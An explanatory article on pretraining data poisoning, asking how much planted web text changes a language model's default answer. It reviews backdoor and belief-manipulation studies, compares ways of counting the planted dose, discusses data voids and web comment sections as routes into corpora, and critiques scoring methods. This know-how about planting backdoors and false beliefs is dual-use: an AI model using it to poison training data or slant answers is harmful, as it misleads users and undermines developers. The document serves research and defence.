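# How much text it takes to change a language model's default answer through pretraining

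## What it means to change a model's default answer through its training text

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers gather a very large body of text, called the corpus, mostly from the public web, and adjust the program until its predictions fit that text. What the model says about products, places or people comes from this process, not from answers typed in by hand. Anyone who publishes on the web can therefore add to the material behind a model's answers. Researchers disagree about how much a person would have to add to change the model's answer to an ordinary question, and part of the disagreement is about what to count.

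### From text to a tendency to answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model processes the training text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that does come next slightly more probable. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns grammar through these small adjustments, and also develops a tendency to say one thing rather than another about a given subject.

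An invented product will help. The Brellin is a water filter that fits on a kitchen tap. Suppose that the corpus contains 100 sentences beginning "The Brellin filter is", and that 90 of them continue with "reliable" and ten with "leaky". Write q for the probability that the model gives to "reliable" after those words, and 1 − q for "leaky". Pretraining minimises the average negative log-probability of the token that came next, which in this case is

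L(q) = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q).

The expression is smallest at q = 0.9, so the best prediction is the frequency in the text. No one tests a water filter at any point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining in much the same way, as an attempt to approximate the distribution the training text comes from, and adds that any real corpus contains errors and half-truths.

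A real model uses the same parameters to predict every sentence, rather than keeping a separate tally for each, so text about other filters, other small brands and product reviews in general also affects what it predicts about the Brellin. Even if the corpus never mentions the Brellin, the model assigns probabilities to every continuation, based on what the corpus contains about similar things. New text about the product may therefore shift the model's predictions by more or by less than its raw frequency would suggest. Experiments are needed to find out which, because arithmetic alone cannot settle it.

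After pretraining, developers turn a model into a chatbot through post-training, in which they train it on example conversations and on judgements about which answers are better. A default answer is what the finished model says about a subject when the prompt contains no special phrase or supplied documents, as when a user asks only "Is the Brellin any good?" Planted text changes the default answer only if its effect outlasts post-training, and much of the effect may not. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the largest dose of this text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points before post-training and by under 3 points after it.

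### Who supplies the text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the training datasets of leading models as an immense number of examples from across the internet, which developers filter and deduplicate. Anyone can add text to much of the internet, for example by editing a Wikipedia article, posting on Reddit or publishing as much as they like on their own website (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*).

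A writer without a website can still get text into training data by commenting on someone else's page. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and detected public comment sections on 3.4% of them. The tools that turn pages into training documents often keep visitors' comments along with the owner's text.

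Publishing text does not ensure that a model will train on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces pages from Nepenthes, a tool that feeds web crawlers an endless maze of generated text. Two Common Crawl archives held 36 such pages. FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, retained one of them among the more than 443 million documents it drew from those two archives. Readable product reviews are unlike these junk pages and could survive at a quite different rate. But the example shows why we need the notion of an effective dose, which is the planted text that the model trains on after developers have filtered and deduplicated the data and repeated the sources they favour.

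### Answers that change for everyone

Poisoning means deliberately adding text to training data to alter a model. Most research on it concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. In the main experiment of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal prose without it. A backdoor for the Brellin might produce glowing praise whenever a prompt contained some odd string of characters, without changing the answer any other user gets.

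Untriggered poisoning changes the answer for every user who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks, three with a trigger and one without, which they call belief manipulation. For belief manipulation, they planted conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another (HP printers to Epson printers, say) or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than models trained without the planted text did.

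Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because testers do not know the phrase that triggers it. An attack on the default answer has no trigger, so anyone can see its effect by asking about the Brellin. The attack is still harder to recognise, because a favourable reply looks just like an honest summary of favourable reviews.

The amount of text that competes with the planted text also differs. An attacker can choose a trigger that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text teaches the model what should follow it. A claim about a real subject meets competing evidence, meaning training text that supports a different answer. There is a great deal of it for the longest river in Asia, but there may be almost none for the Brellin, an obscure product whose name resembles a trigger phrase in this respect. Whether the two are similar enough for results about backdoors to apply is one of the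 harder questions in the field.

### Training and retrieval

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This process, called retrieval, fetches documents when a user asks a question and places them in the prompt. It changes the answer without changing the model. If a chatbot finds a page praising the Brellin and repeats it, the page has influenced one reply. If the page is taken down, it stops influencing answers. Pretraining text changes the model's parameters, and its effect lasts until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. The user sees no link to a source.

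The same web page can be collected for both training and search. OpenAI's documentation for website owners lists separate settings for GPTBot, which collects text for training, and OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for search, so an owner can allow one and block the other. If an owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

Retrieval is far easier to influence, at least on neglected subjects. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 subjects on which the web held little reliable text, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their pages turned up in the replies in 31% of all conditions, and only 26.8% of the planted material that the chatbots cited or used came with any warning. These figures concern search, and the study excludes the poisoning of training data. A page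 that changes a chatbot's answer when it searches may have no effect on the same model with search off, and only an answer given with search off is evidence about the default answer.

### Four ways to count the dose

The poison dose is the amount of planted text in the training data. Researchers state it as a number of documents, a number of tokens, a share of the whole corpus or a share of the text on the topic. The same planted text can look large by one measure and small by another, so a reader who sees only one figure can easily be misled.

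Souly and colleagues' well-known dose of 250 documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, comes to 420,000 tokens, or about 315,000 English words. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, so the planted text made up 0.00016% of its training data. Suppose that all 250 documents are about the Brellin, and that the rest of the corpus has only 20 genuine pages about it, of 1,000 tokens each. Suppose also that the corpus has 100 million tokens of genuine text about a famous rival brand.

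| Measure | Size of the same planted text |
|---|---|
| Documents | 250 |
| Tokens | 420,000 |
| Share of a 260-billion-token corpus | 0.00016% |
| Share of all text on the Brellin | about 95% |
| Share of all text on the famous rival, if the documents concerned that brand instead | about 0.4% |

The last two rows use invented page counts. They illustrate only that a tiny fraction of the corpus can be nearly all of a model's training text about a subject.

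The same amount of planted text can also be a different share of the corpus, depending on the model. The same 420,000 tokens make up a larger share, 0.0035%, of the training data for a model of 600 million parameters, because developers usually train smaller models on less text. A small share can still be a lot of text. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues planted text amounting to 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Document counts can mislead too, because documents vary in length. The comments that Graf and colleagues inserted into archived pages averaged 37.5 words, so it would take about 8,400 of them to fill 420,000 tokens.

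The number of documents or tokens mainly measures how much work it takes to write the planted text, and the share of the corpus measures how thinly that text is spread. Only the share of text on the topic accounts for competing evidence, but it is the hardest of the four to establish. Outsiders cannot search the corpora of most commercial models, and even someone with full access would have to decide whether a general article on limescale counts as text about the Brellin.

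### Data voids and the long tail

The idea that neglected subjects are easy to manipulate is older than chatbots. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for it. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, apply the term to search queries for which the relevant material is scarce, absent or deeply problematic. Their plainest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Hardly anyone searched for the name. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory services generate for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd argue that someone could get a new website onto that page with little effort.

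Part of the trouble was how search engines worked. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that they never reported a lack of information and "were designed to try to return something, anything."

Two parts of this account carry over to training text. First, when few people have written about a subject, a newcomer supplies most of the evidence. Such a subject is a data void in the corpus. Second, a model may answer even when it has nothing to go on. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A model with no information about the Brellin may likewise produce a verdict, and planted text would then have no settled answer to replace.

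The remedy for data voids may also apply to training text. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages does not close a void, because new ones can replace them, and that only good material will fill it. If a developer deletes every planted page about the Brellin, the next corpus will be just as vulnerable to new ones.

Other parts of the account do not transfer to pretraining. A search engine ranks pages, so a single page can dominate by ranking first, whereas each document in pretraining shifts the model only slightly. A search engine can also return a page that exists in one copy, but a model may retain little or nothing of a statement it meets once. Scarce coverage of a subject could therefore make a model's answer easier to change, because there is little text to counter what is planted, or harder, because the model may have little to connect it to. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu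 and Jaidka, 2025) reports that, under equal exposure to false statements, the tested models shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, so we should be cautious about assuming that answers on thinly covered subjects are easier to change.

Timing also differs between search results and a training corpus. After the 2017 shooting at Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, manipulators had hours to fill the search results with a false story before reliable reporting arrived. Most such voids will have closed by the time a developer collects a corpus. But the corpus is fixed once collected, so any void still open then stays open for as long as the model is in use.

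In web search, the long tail is the many queries that few people make. Training text has a long tail too. A long-tail entity is a person, product, place or topic that few training documents mention. It need not be a data void. An obscure mineral with two careful encyclopedia entries, for example, is not one, because the little text about it is good. A void can also open around something famous if people begin to ask about it in words that no reliable source uses. New products tend to be both long-tail entities and data voids. A later edition of the report by Golebiewski and boyd lists newly coined terms among its five kinds of void, because whoever coins a term writes the first pages about it. The maker of the Brellin is in that position on launch day, with no ill intent. Whole languages may be exposed in a similar way. Graf and colleagues suggest that planted text could more easily saturate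 the web in a language with little text online.

### Three views of what decides

Some researchers hold that a small, fixed number of documents is enough to change a model's default answer, regardless of the size of the training corpus. They mainly cite Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents planted a backdoor equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

A rival view is that the default answer depends on the planted text's share of all the text on the topic. Planted text would then have to outweigh the competing evidence, and no fixed number of planted texts would be enough for every subject. Results from Churina and colleagues give this view some support, since their models moved further towards false answers as the share of false text about each fact rose.

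Alternatively, the kind of text may matter more than the amount. A question with its answer, a news report and a bare assertion may teach a model different things even at the same length. If so, two campaigns of 420,000 tokens promoting the Brellin could have quite different results, and none of the four measures of dose would predict which one worked.

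## How a model's stance is measured before and after

To test any of these views, researchers have to score the model's answer before and after it is trained on the planted text. They do this by asking it questions, because they cannot look up a verdict on the Brellin inside the model. The choice of score matters a good deal. On one set of models, two ways of scoring the same preference gave sizes that differed by a factor of four.

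### Questions, answers and held-out wordings

The experimenter first chooses a question and its competing answers. For each fact, Churina and colleagues used one verified answer and one wrong answer, which had to be credible but not easily mistaken for the truth. The answers were cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal, and 1918 and 1922 for the end of the First World War. An opinion question has no verified answer, so the competing answers are usually two products. In the Brellin example, the question is whether the Brellin or the Tarnway, another invented filter, is easier to clean.

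A model may reproduce a planted sentence when the prompt closely matches the planted text, but show no preference otherwise. To rule this out, experimenters word the question in many ways and keep some versions out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues used 50 versions for each of their 100 comparisons, planting 40 and testing on the other ten. The held-out questions still name the same two products in much the same style, so success on them shows little more than that the preference survives rewording.

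### The log-likelihood preference

For each wording, the experimenter takes the probability that the model gives to each answer and computes the log-likelihood preference:

preference = log p(answer A | prompt) − log p(answer B | prompt).

A model's preference between answers A and B can be measured as the log probability of A minus the log probability of B. An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A preference of zero means the two answers are equally probable. With natural logarithms, 0.69 means A is twice as probable as B. This measurement doesn't require the model to generate any text, and it can detect shifts far too small to change a reply.

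Summing log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer favors shorter answers, because every extra token multiplies in another probability below one. Churina and colleagues say, incorrectly, that this sum makes answers of different lengths comparable. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found this problem with small models trained on correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. In one condition, the correct solutions received slightly less than half of the probability. Krestnikov attributed this to the simplicity of the false rules in an early draft, but the false solutions were shorter, by 0.58 tokens on average. When Krestnikov kept only the problems whose solutions had equal length, the correct share rose from 43.5% to 46.7% in the smallest model and from 48.8% to 49.3% in the largest.

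Name-swap scoring compares two answers that contain the same words, so neither gains from being shorter. For example, answer A is "The Brellin is easier to clean than the Tarnway", and answer B is the same sentence with the two names exchanged. Zhang and colleagues scored product comparisons this way, and Graf and colleagues adopted the method for their experiment on company preferences.

Suppose a clean model, trained without the planted text, gives the pro-Brellin sentence a log-probability of −9.2 and the swapped sentence −8.9. Its preference is −0.3, slightly towards the Tarnway. The altered model gives −8.1 and −8.8, a preference of +0.7. The planted text has moved the preference by 1.0, which multiplies the odds in favour of the Brellin by about 2.7.

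Researchers often reduce these scores to the percentage of wordings on which the preference is positive. This percentage is easy to read but leaves out the size of each shift. It rises when the score for a wording moves from −0.1 to +0.1, but not when the score moves from −5 to −0.1.

### Why 50% is not a safe baseline

A clean model, trained without any planted text, can score above the expected 50% on a name-swap test. Graf and colleagues' clean models scored between 51.3% and 56.5% in favour of the companies that the planted text would promote, depending on the model's size and whether it had gone through post-training. This may be because the web contains more praise for one company, or because one name is more common at the start of a sentence.

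A difference of a few points in the baseline matters when the effect is small. After post-training, Graf and colleagues' 709-million-parameter model scored 54.4% at the largest dose. That is 4.4 points above 50% but only 0.9 points above the clean model of the same size and stage, which scored 53.5%.

The baseline can also be well below 50%. For factual comparisons, Zhang and colleagues always planted the wrong answer, so a clean model that has learned the fact will start out favouring the right one. For product comparisons, they randomly chose which product to promote, so clean scores would average 50% over many draws, though any one draw may be higher or lower. In both cases, they correctly reported the increase over unpoisoned models.

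The clean baseline should match the altered model in everything except the planted text. Churina and colleagues further trained models that had already finished pretraining, so they also trained controls for the same length on unpoisoned text. Without such controls, a change caused by further training on any text could be mistaken for an effect of the poison.

Even with a clean baseline, the order in which a question names the options can distort the score. In all nine sample prompts that Graf and colleagues print, the favoured company comes first (Citroen or Renault, Boeing or Airbus, Pfizer or Moderna). If the rest of their prompts follow the same order, a model could raise its score by learning to endorse whichever name comes first, without learning anything about Citroen. Some of Zhang and colleagues' example questions name the favoured product second. The safest course is to ask every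 question in both orders and average the results.

The last step is to report the difference together with its spread, which comes from the seed and the choice of wordings. The seed is the number that fixes a model's random starting parameters and often the order of its training text, so two models that differ only in their seed will score slightly differently. Suppose we train four clean models and four altered ones and test each on 20 held-out wordings about the Brellin. The clean models favour it on 10, 11, 11 and 12 wordings, and the altered models on 14, 15, 15 and 16. The average difference is 20 percentage points, and the two groups do not overlap. A difference of three points would be less than one wording out of 20, and we could not tell it from chance.

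Training is expensive, so runs are seldom repeated. Graf and colleagues' table of results gives no spread over seeds, and the scores after post-training look noisy. For the 709-million-parameter model, the smallest dose raised the preference by 1.5 points and a dose a hundred times larger raised it by 0.9. Differences of that size are weak evidence. For the main results, Krestnikov reports the standard deviation over four seeds and, for each run, an interval from resampling the test problems 5,000 times.

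### One truth against several falsehoods

Comparing the true answer with one false answer at a time can also overstate a model's preference for the truth, and running more seeds does not fix this. Suppose half the training text on a question gives the true answer and the other half is divided equally among five false ones. A model that matches these frequencies gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.1. The true answer is five times as likely as any one false answer, so it wins all five comparisons. An experimenter could then report a 100% preference for the truth only because the other half of the probability is split among different false answers.

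In general, if half the text is false and the false half takes N equally common forms, a frequency-matching model sets 0.5 against 0.5/N and the truth wins whenever N is at least two. Krestnikov's correction is to add up all the false answers before comparing:

summed share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ)).

In the example this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, as it should. If the corpus has K false answers for every true one, a model that matches the corpus frequencies gets 1/(K + 1), and only a higher value shows a preference for the true answer.

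The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model saw each problem once with the right solution and once with a random error. In a test that averages over tokens, it ranked the right solution above the error it had seen in 87.4% of pairs. Measured by total probability, the right solution's share was 77.6% against that single error and 59.0% against every error that could have occurred. In another experiment, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two. The right answer's success rate in pairwise tests rose from 47% to 79%, while its share of the summed probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The current version of the paper withdraws the first version's main argument, which was based on the rise in the pairwise tests.

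The same error can favor planted text, because a campaign tends to repeat one message while honest critics complain about different things. For example, genuine reviews of the Brellin might call it leaky, slow, noisy, bulky or expensive equally often, and someone might then plant about as much text calling it reliable.

| | Clean model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "reliable" | 0.05 | 0.50 |
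| Probability of each of the five complaints | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Pairwise tests that "reliable" wins | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Summed share of "reliable" | 5% | 50% |

The pairwise tests show a complete reversal, from 0% to 100%, when the model has only moved from near-unanimous complaint to an even split. Subtracting the clean baseline does not correct this error.

Probability can also split among different wordings of one answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same thing, so a correct answer can lose because its probability is split. They correct for this by comparing each option's probability with how likely that option already was in that kind of task. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) instead groups synonyms together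 when defining the model's prediction. It also shows that splitting cannot have changed the winner if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, with 0.55 on one answer, 0.35 on another and 0.10 elsewhere, the runner-up could reach at most 0.45.

The summed share is seriously limited because someone must list every false answer, which is feasible for generated mathematics but not for most natural text. Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs with one name replaced, where about 2,800 substitutes were possible. Even a clean model gave the right name only 5.6% of the total probability across the listed names. Small models also assign some probability to answers that never occurred in training, so the summed share, like any other score, needs a clean baseline.

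### Reading what the model writes

A model may assign one sentence a higher probability than another without being likely to write either, and users see only the text it writes. Its stance can instead be measured by letting it answer freely. Churina and colleagues classed each generated answer as correct, poisoned or ambiguous, where ambiguous answers matched neither candidate or expressed no clear preference. They asked about each fact in ten formats, including direct questions, sentences to complete, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

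The third category, ambiguous answers, typically made up 25% to 35% of the total. A log-likelihood preference would have assigned each of these to one side or the other. After training on English falsehoods, the models' English answers moved towards the planted alternative, while their answers to the same questions in Russian were more often ambiguous. However, the ambiguous category may group careful hedges with refusals and garbled replies.

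Splitting also affects free generation. Suppose a model gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each of five falsehoods 0.1. If it always writes its most probable answer, it will write the truth every time. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, it will write the truth half the time. These results are valid for measuring what users will read, since splitting affects that too, but they are not evidence that training favours the truth. Experimenters should therefore state how they generated the answers.

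Free generation is hardest to replace for open questions. A name-swap prompt already names the Brellin, but many buyers will simply ask which water filter to get. A model could prefer the Brellin to the Tarnway in every comparison and still never mention it in reply to that question. Testing for this requires asking the open question many times, counting how often each brand appears, and comparing the counts with those from a clean model.

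Longer answers need a judge, usually another language model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained finished chatbots on synthetic documents that supported a false claim, then had a judge decide whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. They excluded ambiguous answers and refusals from the score. On recent events, the clean model refused 50% of the time and the altered model 20%. If 80% of each model's answers had supported the false claim, the score would have shown no change, even though the share of all askers who received the false claim would have risen from 40% to 64%. Questions about new products are likely to prompt similar refusals, so studies of them should report the refusal rate alongside the score.

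Judges also need a rule for answers that attribute the claim to someone else. A lenient judge may count both "Reviewers call the Brellin reliable" and "The Brellin is reliable" as the planted answer, though only the second makes the claim directly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests facts supplied in the prompt and counts an answer as a failure if it cites the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning.

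### Neighbouring questions and pressure

A model trained to give a planted answer may only repeat it, or may also apply it to related questions. Slocum and colleagues tested this with tasks that never mention the planted claim. They trained a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, then had it write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Results can differ between tests, so a single test is not enough to judge whether the planting worked. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

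Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, turn the idea into a single score. For each fact they ask the main question and about eight neighbouring questions, on matters such as what the answer presupposes or implies. They sample repeated answers and compute

neighbour consistency = f₀ × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m),

where f₀ is the fraction of correct answers to the main question and f₁ to fₘ are the fractions for the m neighbours. The second factor is a geometric mean, so one bad neighbour costs a great deal. A model that always gets the main question right, and scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three neighbours, ends up with 0.43, where an ordinary average of the neighbours would give 0.63.

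Xu and colleagues built the score for true facts. To use it on a planted claim, one would count the answers that follow from the claim instead of the correct ones. This works for a claim about a baking temperature, which has definite consequences, but less well for "the Brellin is the best filter", which strictly implies little.

They also tested answers under pressure by taking 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and adding misleading material to the prompt, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so repeating a correct answer every time is weak evidence that the answer is stable. Neighbour consistency predicted stability somewhat better. In one test of peer pressure on the same model, accuracy fell from 100% to 82.4% for the most consistent 35% of facts and from 99.4% to 70.8% for the least consistent 35%.

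Slocum and colleagues applied a different kind of pressure by telling the altered model that its training had included something false, or by having a second model argue with it over four turns. Most of the planted claims survived, except the most absurd ones. But each model had trained on 40,000 documents about a single claim, far more than 250 web pages, so their result does not show that a lightly planted answer would survive. An answer that collapsed under pressure could still do harm, because these tests add an argument or a rival source to the prompt, and someone who asks only whether the Brellin is any good does not.

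## The view that a small fixed number of documents is enough

Researchers used to describe a pretraining attack by the percentage of the corpus that the attacker controls. In most of their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues set this at 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. On this view, large models are fairly safe because the attacker's work grows with the corpus.

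Souly and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the corpus. If they are right, and if the same holds for default answers, the maker of the Brellin would need the same small number of pages whether the next corpus has six billion tokens or 260 billion. A larger corpus also takes in more of the web, so there would be more places to put them. The evidence for this view is good for backdoors. There is much less evidence for default answers, and most of it comes from a single experiment run for another purpose.

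### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions, and trained each of the 24 combinations with three different seeds.

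To test for the backdoor, they gave each model 300 ordinary openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is visibly incoherent by that point.

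With 250 documents, models of every size passed this test easily, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training. Halfway through, a 13-billion-parameter model had been trained on as many planted documents as a 600-million-parameter one, but on more than 20 times as much ordinary text. The backdoor was still about equally developed in both, and the models matched most closely with 500 documents.

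The runs on half and double the usual amount of text help separate the effects of model size and corpus size. In the rest of the experiment the two grow together, so an effect of one could hide an effect of the other. A 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor about as well from 24 billion tokens as from 6 billion, even though the same planted documents were diluted fourfold and the model had no extra parameters to make up for it.

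### A second behaviour, and a slow-growing formula

Because gibberish is a crude behavior to plant, Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published snapshot taken halfway through its training, and mixed in planted passages. The planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When they plotted the backdoor's success against the number of planted passages the model had seen so far, the different mixtures fell on roughly the same curve.

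They also varied how much ordinary text Pythia was trained on first. Starting from snapshots taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, they trained it on batches made up entirely of planted passages. Four such batches were enough at every snapshot, although the latest had trained on four times as much text as the earliest.

A batch held 1,024 passages, so four batches come to about 4,000, far more than 250. Part of the gap probably comes from packing the planted passages into so few batches. Souly and colleagues found that a model needs more planted passages when many of them share a batch, and they suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on planted text. Whatever the cause, the fixed number of passages required differs from one set-up to another.

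Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on example conversations, gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues mixed planted examples into training sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, and fitted a formula to the results:

s = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here s is the success rate, n is the size of the training set and k is the number of planted examples. To find how fast k must grow with n, hold s fixed and solve:

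k = log( log n / log(0.86/s) ) / log(1/0.86)

The required number of planted examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, the number of training examples. Going from 1,000 training examples to 100,000 adds log(5/3)/log(1/0.86), or between three and four planted examples, whatever success rate the attacker wants. For pretraining on Pythia, the researchers found no dependence on the amount of data. They also warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so this one is a poor guide to a corpus of billions of documents.

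### What further training removes

A backdoor fades when training continues without the planted text. Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the planted passages earlier in training. They tested three arrangements and could not explain the pattern from those. In a related run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean text as the one before.

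This fading offers limited protection if the developer shuffles the corpus, because the planted documents are then spread throughout training and little clean text follows the last of them.

Training on text that counteracts the planted behaviour reduces it far more quickly. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples in which an assistant answers German questions in English, and the success rate dropped almost to zero. This defence is artificial because a developer would have to know which behaviour to correct. But the result is still relevant to default answers, because ordinary text about a product may counteract a planted claim without anyone intending it to.

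### Harder behaviours need more text

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and at least one does. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted an action set off by a trigger in models that they then trained to carry out tasks on a computer. They measured success after all post-training, and counted a prompt as a success if the action appeared in any of 32 attempts. Even by this lenient measure, 250 documents produced no successes in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, the best result was success on 1.4% of prompts.

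The runs with 50,000 documents do not fit the fixed-number view well. The success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. But each figure comes from a single run. At a higher dose, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so the differences between model sizes may well be due to chance.

In the same work, Hu and colleagues found that larger models learned more from an equal amount of planted text, which helps to explain why a fixed number of documents might suffice. They trained all three sizes of model on 100 billion tokens each, with planted text at 0.1%, so that only model size changed. As the models grew, the average success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for one kind of trigger, and from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5% for a rarer one.

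To explain their result, Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects may roughly cancel. The planted documents are more thinly spread through a larger model's training text, but a larger model needs fewer examples to learn from. If so, whether the number of documents needed stays constant depends partly on developers continuing to enlarge models and corpora together. A small model trained on vastly more text than usual might need more than 250 documents. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text are evidence against this, but they cover only a fourfold range.

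### From triggers to default answers

Souly and colleagues did not test any change that appears without a trigger. Graf and colleagues did, in a training experiment on whether text like that in web comments affects a model at all. They reported the amount of such text as a percentage, but if we convert the percentages to counts, we can also read the results as a test of the fixed-number view.

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. Each run promoted one company over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the favoured company for qualities such as reliability, safety and cost. They planted 40 of these in the training data and kept 20 for testing. They repeated the 40 texts enough to make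 up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens in each run. They scored the models by swapping the company names, then scored them again after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, on data that contained no planted text.

Sorted by percentage, the results look untidy. At 0.001%, the preference rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and by 11.2 points in the largest. But 0.001% is 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The number of planted tokens is

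40 × parameters × planted share,

so a 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% trained on 40 × 65,000,000 × 0.0001 = 260,000 of them. The table below puts all 15 results in order of this number. The token counts are this calculation and do not appear in the original paper. The changes are those that Graf and colleagues report, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

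| Planted tokens (calculated) | Parameters | Share of corpus | Change before instruction tuning | Change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150M | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
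| 1.04 million | 260M | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.84 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6 million | 150M | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260M | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709M | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the change grows fairly smoothly with the number of planted tokens. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points. About 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although that model had trained on 11 times as much text, so the planted share was only a tenth as large. With ten times as many planted tokens, the changes were 18.6 and 17.6 points, respectively. Beyond that, the effect levels off near 20 points, and 52 million tokens had no more effect than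 2.6 million.

One comparison fits less well. The 1.3-billion-parameter model moved by 11.2 points on 520,000 planted tokens, while the 150-million-parameter model moved by 16.0 on 600,000, a larger gap than 15% more text should produce. Still, the number of planted tokens predicts these results much better than their share of the corpus does, which is the best evidence that the fixed-number view carries over to default answers.

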